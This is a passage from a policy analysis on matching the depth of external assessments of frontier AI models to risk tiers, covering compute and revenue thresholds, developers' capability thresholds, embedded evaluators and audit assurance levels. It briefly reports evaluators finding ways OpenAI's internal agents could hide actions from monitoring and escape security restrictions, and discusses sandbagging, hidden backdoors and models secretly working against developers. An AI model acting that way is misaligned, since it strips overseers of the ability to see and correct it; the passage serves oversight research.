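However, the argument about ability to pay is weak for companies that have crossed the compute threshold. The startup spent about $140 million on computing for one training run, and an investigation that used $400,000 of computing would add about 0.3% to that. A company can have plenty of money despite having little revenue, and one that can't afford an external assessment probably can't afford to train a model with 10^26 operations either.

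California's legislature explained in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold already spares most of those companies. The revenue threshold spares small companies at the frontier, and the legislature's explanation doesn't cover them. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need to pass further laws.

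The second condition for a workable tier is that it tracks how bad a failure would be, and revenue does this poorly. If the startup's model can help someone build a biological weapon, the potential harm is just as great when the company earns only $40 million. Its low revenue might even reflect a riskier way of releasing the model. A company that publishes a model's weights for free may earn almost nothing from it, yet anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the refusal training, and the company can't take them back. A retailer with billions in sales, on the other hand, would be a large frontier developer if it trained a single model above the compute threshold, even if that model were harmless.

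The laws' heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. They therefore leave out a startup with too little revenue, however much compute it uses. They also leave out efficient models made by rich companies, because a large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its models above 10^26 operations. If GPT-5 fell below that line, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, these laws would not require OpenAI's framework to cover it. Brundage and colleagues' proposal would avoid this problem because a model would need to cross only one of several thresholds.

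California could correct some of this. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must try to keep the "large" tier for well-resourced developers, and consider whether companies can tell early and easily if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. These are sensible tests of whether a tier is practical, much like the first condition. But the law doesn't list the severity of possible harm among the factors the department must consider, so the review could make the revenue threshold easier to apply without making it a better measure of danger.

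The states do better on the third condition, a fixed list of minimum tasks, because each tier comes with definite duties. Illinois is stricter than the EU's Code in one respect, because its annual audit has no exception for developers that can't find a qualified assessor. But that audit is the only task outsiders must perform, and it is the same for every developer above the threshold. A developer with $600 million in revenue and one safe model has the same audit duty as one with $60 billion and several dangerous models.

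Revenue would be more useful for deciding who pays. New York and Illinois already charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. A state could use similar fees to fund external evaluations of dangerous models from companies with little revenue. A startup's model could then get as thorough an examination as an established company's, without the startup paying the full cost.

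## Developers' own capability thresholds

A capability threshold sorts a model by what it can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all written such thresholds into public safety frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. Auditors in Illinois will also compare a developer's conduct with documents of this kind.

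When a model reaches a threshold, its developer usually has to strengthen the safeguards. It rarely has to let anyone else examine the model.

### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

All four frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, so they are easiest to compare in this domain. The table paraphrases definitions from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The OpenAI document is the framework's second version, and in May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

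| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
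| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | "High": the model helps significantly towards a catastrophic scenario, but not enough for someone to carry it out | "Critical": the model uniquely enables someone to carry out such a scenario, and safeguards can't sufficiently reduce the risk |

Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same two thresholds, a lower one for beginners and known weapons and a higher one for experts and new weapons. Both companies also use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures its lower threshold against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests measuring its higher one against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore can't leave its tier just because a competitor has released one that gives the same help.

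Meta defines its highest tier by the risk that remains after safeguards, while the other companies define their tiers by what the model can do. A developer using Meta's definition could therefore place a model in too low a tier if it overestimates its safeguards.

The second condition is that a tier should track how bad a failure would be, and capability thresholds satisfy it much better than compute or revenue does. If a small company's efficient model and a large company's expensive one could give a beginner the same help, either both would reach Anthropic's lower threshold or neither would. One model can also be in a high tier for biology and a low one for cyberattacks. But the thresholds use the words "significantly" and "meaningful", so two competent experts could test the same model and disagree about its tier.

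### What outsiders must do at each threshold

At its lower biological threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (filters for dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. At the higher threshold, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and send policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early. Neither threshold requires an outside assessment. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must describe tests of the models, but outsiders conduct the tests only "as appropriate".

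Only one of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated AI research, can make external assessment compulsory. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress speeds up dramatically and automation is the probable cause. Anthropic must then obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers such a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

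The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted copy of the report. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on whether the information is adequate, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree, how the company could reduce the risks, and whether the redactions are reasonable. The policy doesn't require them to test a model or give them a right to access one. They receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, so their comments can arrive too late to affect the decision.

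Suppose Anthropic had one model that could guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, and another that could replace the company's researchers but knew little biology. The first would need strong filters but no outside reviewer. The second would need a reviewer if Anthropic redacted much of its Risk Report, but not if it published nearly everything. This is partly reasonable because anyone can criticise a full report, but even a full report doesn't let outsiders check whether the company's own testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

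The policy provides for external assessment in two other ways. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review of any Risk Report. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like the Illinois audit, this check covers the company's compliance and does not change with its models' capabilities.

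OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High capability level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. Its framework provides for outside tests of capabilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. OpenAI may also seek outside tests of safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold. The framework therefore links outside testing to a tier but doesn't require it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the parts on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and so commit the company to little.

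The 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta also leave external testing to the developer's judgement. None of the four companies attaches a list of external tests to its biological thresholds, so these thresholds fail the third condition, a fixed list of minimum tasks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly meets this condition, because the policy sets out what reviewers must cover. But the policy has only one such list and adds no tasks for a more dangerous model.

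### Commitments that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to setting minimum tasks, though for Anthropic's own testers. It set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, required a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, and allowed at most three months between rounds of testing. The 2024 version extended the interval to six months and replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with more general requirements, such as matching the effort attackers would make.

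Those fixed requirements made shortfalls easy to see. In a 2024 review, included in its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had designed the tests in one domain without the sixfold buffer. It also admitted that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An outside auditor could have found the first two by checking the company's records against the required numbers, but to establish the third would need to argue about whether a test had matched a likely attacker's effort.

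Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a larger commitment. GovAI explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version still allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and puts the most demanding protections among the recommendations.

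Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety case if it clearly has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match.

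The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for the change, among other things, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new version, replies that Anthropic could always revise its promises, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself. Either way, when a threshold no longer stops development automatically, more depends on the company's argument that its models are safe, so it is more important for someone outside the company to check that argument.

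### A threshold that METR examined first

METR reviewed Anthropic's position on automated research before the company declared that it had met the threshold. The part of the threshold at issue is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) gain. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

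METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval contains 2, the scores alone couldn't establish whether the pace of progress had doubled. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute.

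Anthropic gave METR deep access by sharing benchmark scores for unreleased models and letting it interview Anthropic's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at released models could still have claimed that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. In this case, deeper assessment supplied evidence about the danger that the threshold describes, as the fourth condition requires.

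In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's judgement that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe the important redactions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers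 how to go faster.

METR published both documents on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to declare that it had met the threshold. It based this view on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In an assessment dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold.

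Both statements can be true, but together they expose a gap in the July policy. The policy requires external review when a Risk Report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has declared that its *rate of progress* crosses it. The company could therefore be past the threshold without any model that triggers a review. Its next Risk Report is due within six months of the August one. Anthropic will probably seek a review anyway, since METR has already done several, but under the current wording it could argue that it doesn't have to. IEEE 1012 avoids this problem by assigning every level to a particular piece of software.

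### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike someone who receives a finished model for a week, an embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, and talk to the people who make them.

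Anthropic first announced an arrangement with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to test models and their safeguards. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can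 publicly dispute the redactions.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- Those in the third, currently METR, have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

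These tiers classify evaluators rather than models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It therefore has the least access and the weakest right to publish, even though it is examining one of the gravest risks. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding both after the review, so this may be a trial period. An integrity level would instead set the depth of assessment according to the model's danger, and the developer would then have to find an evaluator it could trust with the necessary access.

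OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a way for coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

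On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will check OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement close to what IEEE calls integrated IV&V.

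The table compares four of the assessments at the two companies.

| Assessment | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Private Risk Report, unreleased models' scores, interviews | Full conclusions, but most of the key evidence redacted |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | 3 weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
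| Apollo on subversion at OpenAI | 4 months, with six people | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | 6 weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Capability tiers did not determine the depth of any of these assessments. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic concerned a threshold that the company hadn't yet declared met, so the policy's minimum rule didn't require the work. OpenAI's four new agreements concern alignment and safeguards, not whether a particular model has reached High or Critical capability for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks reflect different questions and agreements, not how dangerous the two models were.

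OpenAI presents its agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have much less access than Altman pledged. The projects are short, assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

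### The case for discretion

Developers have good reasons to want external assessment to stay flexible. Anthropic replaced its fixed figures for elicitation and buffers because specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It lengthened the interval between rounds of testing because the shorter one had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It describes external review of Risk Reports as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. A company may also want to try an evaluator on a small project before sharing secrets with it that a competitor would value.

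These are better reasons for leaving the methods open than for leaving the amount of scrutiny open. Minimum tasks take some choices away from the organisation that saves time and money by choosing less scrutiny. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI, but its agreement covers a single training run, and a second project still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised employee-like access. When he asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, nobody had a good answer.

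Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which companies must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

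Such a law could attach external tasks to thresholds that developers already use. When a model reached the lower biological threshold, for instance, outside specialists could receive a version that doesn't refuse requests and a guaranteed number of weeks to test its capabilities and attack its filters. At the higher threshold, they could also get access to training records and enough time to work through the design of a new weapon with experts, under tight security. The specialists would still choose their own tests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions are similar enough that one list of tasks could serve both companies.

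## Levels that grade the assessment instead of the system

A risk tier describes how dangerous a model is, while an assurance level describes how confident we can be in an assessment's conclusions. The two can vary independently. A team could spend two years confirming that one model is harmless and only an afternoon assessing another that could help someone build a weapon. A high assurance level also doesn't mean that the findings are favorable. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

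The two scales are easy to confuse because both use the word "assurance". The "design assurance levels" in DO-178C grade airborne software by the harm its failure would cause. Financial auditors use "limited" and "reasonable" assurance to grade their own assessment of a company's accounts.

IEEE 1012 uses integrity levels to match the depth of assessment to the danger a system poses. Researchers have described several depths of assessment for frontier AI in detail, but they have mostly not specified which models need which depth.

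### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty", and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
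| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the internals, with all safeguards removable | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, plus tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

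At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try briefly to defeat the safeguards, read some internal documents and interview a few key staff. They take the company's word for much of the rest, such as how it trained the model. Some professions wouldn't call work this limited an audit. The auditors can find abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working exploit code, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would miss an ability that takes sophisticated elicitation to bring out, or a model the company hadn't mentioned. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

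Auditors at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests and use the model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They read decision records and interview staff in several departments to learn whether practice matches policy. They also compare statistical "signatures" to confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited. These checks can expose carelessness, or a developer that reported only its best results. The auditors might conclude that they reproduced the developer's capability tests and that the developer followed its release procedure. But they still assume that their samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

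AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. Auditors can examine any system, document or decision, and automated tools monitor the models continuously. Auditors also check the company's records of computing use against its declared training runs, so they could conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors. A company could still fool them by corrupting the monitoring tools or the hardware, but that would take great skill.

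AAL-4 is for cases where a well-resourced company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

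### Whether auditors were ready in 2026

Auditors had reached AAL-1 before 2026. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and found that most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. Requiring AAL-1 for every frontier model would therefore mean much more scrutiny for many developers, although Fortune (2026) likens the level to the external evaluations that AI companies already use.

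It is harder to tell whether auditors met the date for AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues thought this level would first require better protection for trade secrets and more standardised methods. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators were still working without a uniform set of rules. California's governor has asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

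So mid-2026 looks too early for AAL-2 to be a standard service, though a company could have commissioned such an audit privately. METR's 11-week investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered one question rather than all of the company's safety practices.

Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors in the company as one route towards AAL-3. METR's team with employee-like access at Anthropic resembles this, but Anthropic doesn't let the team see its models' architecture, which AAL-3 auditors would need to see.

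### What "appropriate" access could mean

The EU's Code of Practice defines "appropriate" access through best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these three standards. Each level in the table includes everything in the levels above it.

| Access level | Model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
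| AL1, best practice | Query versions with and without safeguards, and read the model's reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, state of the art | Fine-tune the model, see the probabilities of its outputs and the filters' responses | Tool settings and the developer's testing methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
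| AL3, more innovative | See and change the model's internal values, and test its filters separately | Full test reports, detailed contents of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, when the release decision depends on the results |

Even AL1 calls for more time than developers have usually given. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

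They would let a developer mix levels, for example by giving evaluators deep access to the model but little information about its training. More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. But evaluators who can only ask the model questions would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, even if they had the whole training dataset.

Access levels describe what evaluators receive, and assurance levels describe how far others can rely on the evaluators' conclusions. Full access to a model's internals provides little assurance if the evaluators lack the skill or staff to use it. A regulator would therefore need to specify both the access and the tasks evaluators must carry out with it.

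It would also need to avoid shorthand such as "black-box" and "grey-box", which researchers use inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues' definitions put it under grey-box, but they also include it in AAL-1, which they describe as black-box. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about a rule that required "grey-box access" without listing what that includes.

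### Pairing risk tiers with assurance levels

Neither proposal specifies how deep an assessment each risk tier requires. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those developers might be companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Brundage and colleagues note that a law could require different assurance levels at different thresholds, but they decline to choose the thresholds because the choice depends on too many factors.

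Charnock and colleagues come closer by suggesting which releases might suit each access level. However, they base these suggestions mostly on how much a model has improved, which can differ from how dangerous it is. A model that suddenly became much better at translation might get AL2, while a small update that let a model guide a beginner through making a pathogen might get only AL1. They leave the question of how much risk should require deeper access for future research.

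The table below shows a hypothetical version of the missing rule for one kind of harm, biological weapons. Its tiers use the two thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI define similarly, and they describe the model before safeguards are applied. Each row adds to the tasks in the row above.

| Risk tier | Minimum external tasks | Access and time | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model below both thresholds | Test biological capabilities without refusals; review the developer's own results | AL1, 20 business days | AAL-1 |
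| Can help beginners make known weapons | Fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities; attack its filters; rerun a sample of the developer's tests | AL2, 40 business days | AAL-2 |
| Can help experts develop new weapons | Search the internals for concealed abilities; run trials with experts under tight security; check training records and protection of the weights | AL3, 60 business days, then continuous monitoring | AAL-2 now, AAL-3 once feasible |

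Some of these entries are based on published proposals. Brundage and colleagues recommend the AAL-1 minimum. Most of the tasks in the first two rows come from their descriptions of AAL-1 and AAL-2 or from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, who suggest AL1 for low-risk models. The Code gives 20 business days as an example.

The 40 and 60 days are invented, and so is the choice to tie AL2, AL3, AAL-2 and AAL-3 to biological thresholds. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 for a group of developers rather than for models with a particular ability. They say only that some systems will eventually merit the highest levels.

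Even the first row requires real capability tests, because assessors need a way to find out when a model belongs in a higher tier. IEEE 1012 requires criticality analysis at every level for a similar reason.

A risk tier applies to a single model, but an AAL grades an audit that also covers the company. A regulator could borrow IEEE's rule that a system takes the highest level among its parts. A developer with one model in the top tier would then need the top level of audit for its security and decision-making, while its harmless models would need only the shorter list of tests.

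### What deeper access reveals

The fourth condition for a workable tier is that the extra tasks add confidence about the failure in question. For some tests, deeper access should help for simple statistical reasons. Suppose a test asks a model to answer yes or no to a request for help with an attack, and the model says yes once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read the answers has about a 10% chance of seeing a yes in 1,000 tries, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible answer needs only one query to measure that risk. Longer answers are harder to analyse, but Charnock and colleagues expect access to probabilities to make estimates more accurate for them too.

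Charnock and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal values and exposed dangerous abilities that ordinary questions had missed. Other researchers found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors. But the best evidence for full access comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, external evaluators hadn't tested a closed model with full access. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how many more dangers each access level would reveal, so a regulator can't use their review to judge whether another month of testing is worth the money.

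Evaluators given deeper access to closed systems have found real problems. METR and Redwood Research found the two flaws in OpenAI's controls on its agents with three weeks of access to internal code and documents, and could hardly have found them by questioning the public model. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic drew on scores that outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government institutes details of their safeguards' design and known weaknesses, which helped the institutes look for further vulnerabilities.

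None of these cases included a second team examining the same system with less access. They show that deep access can reveal serious problems, but not how often a team with less access would have found them too. A trial with a deliberately hidden ability would measure that better.

Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 adds evidence about what a model can do, because auditors test it harder and check the developer's results. Much of what AAL-3 and AAL-4 add is protection against deceit by the developer. For example, taking apart a chip might reveal that a company has tampered with the hardware to conceal a training run, but it wouldn't show whether a model could explain how to make a pathogen.

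The right assurance level depends on the developer's reasons to deceive as well as the model's danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels for companies with strong incentives to cut corners. A risk tier measures only the danger, so regulators would need a separate reason to require AAL-4, such as evidence of past concealment or the demands of a treaty. Lower levels can't be relied on to catch a deceptive developer, since even financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

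### Cost and the shortage of assessors

Audits at these levels would cost little compared with training the largest models. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in computing. An AAL-1 audit would add less than 1% to that, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit about 1.4%. For a $7 million run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, AAL-1 would add 4% to 9% and AAL-2 at least 14%. The added cost is a good reason not to require AAL-2 for every model above a compute threshold, but a weaker reason not to require it for the few models that could help someone make a weapon.

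Costly audits can also make assessors less independent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small organisations that could come to depend on the companies they examine. They cite research that found such incentives bias financial audits in management's favour. A small assessor would find it harder to risk losing a $1 million contract than a $300,000 one. Insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any of these.

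The shortage of people is a bigger constraint than money. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred specialists includes roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. New organisations don't always add assessors. AVERI, a research institute Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, was raising money for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. But Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans only pilot projects and isn't trying to become an auditor.

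Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which assigns six people for four months (24 person-months), gives a rough idea of what this workforce could do. If 300 specialists did nothing else, they could complete 150 such projects a year, fewer than two for each of the 81 models forecast to exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. In practice they could complete far fewer, because an expert on deception can't stand in for a virologist, and an AAL-3 audit would occupy its lead auditors for years.

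The supply of assessors can grow. Brundage and colleagues think assessors could probably provide the lower levels widely by drawing on academics and larger professional firms, but couldn't immediately provide the highest levels for every developer. The capacity that Anthropic and Accenture plan to fund should also help. In the meantime, the shortage strengthens the case for risk tiers.

### False confidence

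An audit could make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings. Financial auditors face a similar problem. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused. Penalties may also do little to deter auditors. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

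Assurance levels partly answer this objection because auditors must state what they could have missed. A customer who reads that an AAL-1 audit found no dangerous cyber ability can also read that the auditors had three weeks and wouldn't have detected deliberate concealment. But rating agencies also had a detailed scale, and banks still shopped for better grades. Brundage and colleagues require a payer other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above, so developers could still pay their auditors at both levels that might be feasible now.

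Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body that could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. Under their proposal, a certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the developer makes an important change to the system.

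A hurried reader could also take "high assurance" to mean "very safe". An auditor could avoid this by publishing the risk tier and the assurance level together. Readers could then see that a model described as "able to help beginners make known weapons, assessed at AAL-1" needs a deeper assessment, which they couldn't tell from "AAL-1" alone.

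## Setting a tier before capabilities are known

A rule that sets minimum assessment tasks for each risk tier helps only if someone knows which tier a new model belongs in. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to give outside assessors 20 or 60 business days with a model, and the 60-day assessment is for models that can help experts develop new weapons. That ability may not show until assessors have fine-tuned the model, searched its internals and watched experts work with it, and these tasks are all part of the deeper assessments. The regulator may therefore need the results of a deep assessment to decide whether to require one.

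A tier set too low is harder to detect than one set too high. If the regulator sets the tier too high, assessors examine the system closely, find little, and lower the tier, so the mistake wastes money but is discovered. If the tier is too low, assessors look only briefly and also find little, which seems to confirm the tier. Nobody learns of the mistake until another team looks harder or someone uses a capability the assessors missed.

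### Why software mostly avoids the circle

An integrity level depends on a component's job, which the customer decides before anyone writes code. The team could therefore put the infusion pump's dose controller at level 4 without knowing whether the controller worked.

How much harm a frontier model could do depends on its capabilities, which assessors are still trying to determine. An engineer can specify that a program will set a patient's dose, but a developer who trains a model to write better code can't specify how good it will become at breaking into other people's software.

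Software can also be assigned the wrong level at first. The team set the level of the pump's history log too low and corrected it only when they repeated the criticality analysis. Repeated reviews could work for AI too, but they will have more to correct, because a general-purpose model has no specification on which to base a reliable first tier.

### How far developers can forecast capabilities

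A model's tier could be set without first assessing the model if developers could predict its abilities from its training plan. They can predict some things well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It had also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it found other abilities hard to predict. On one reasoning task, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

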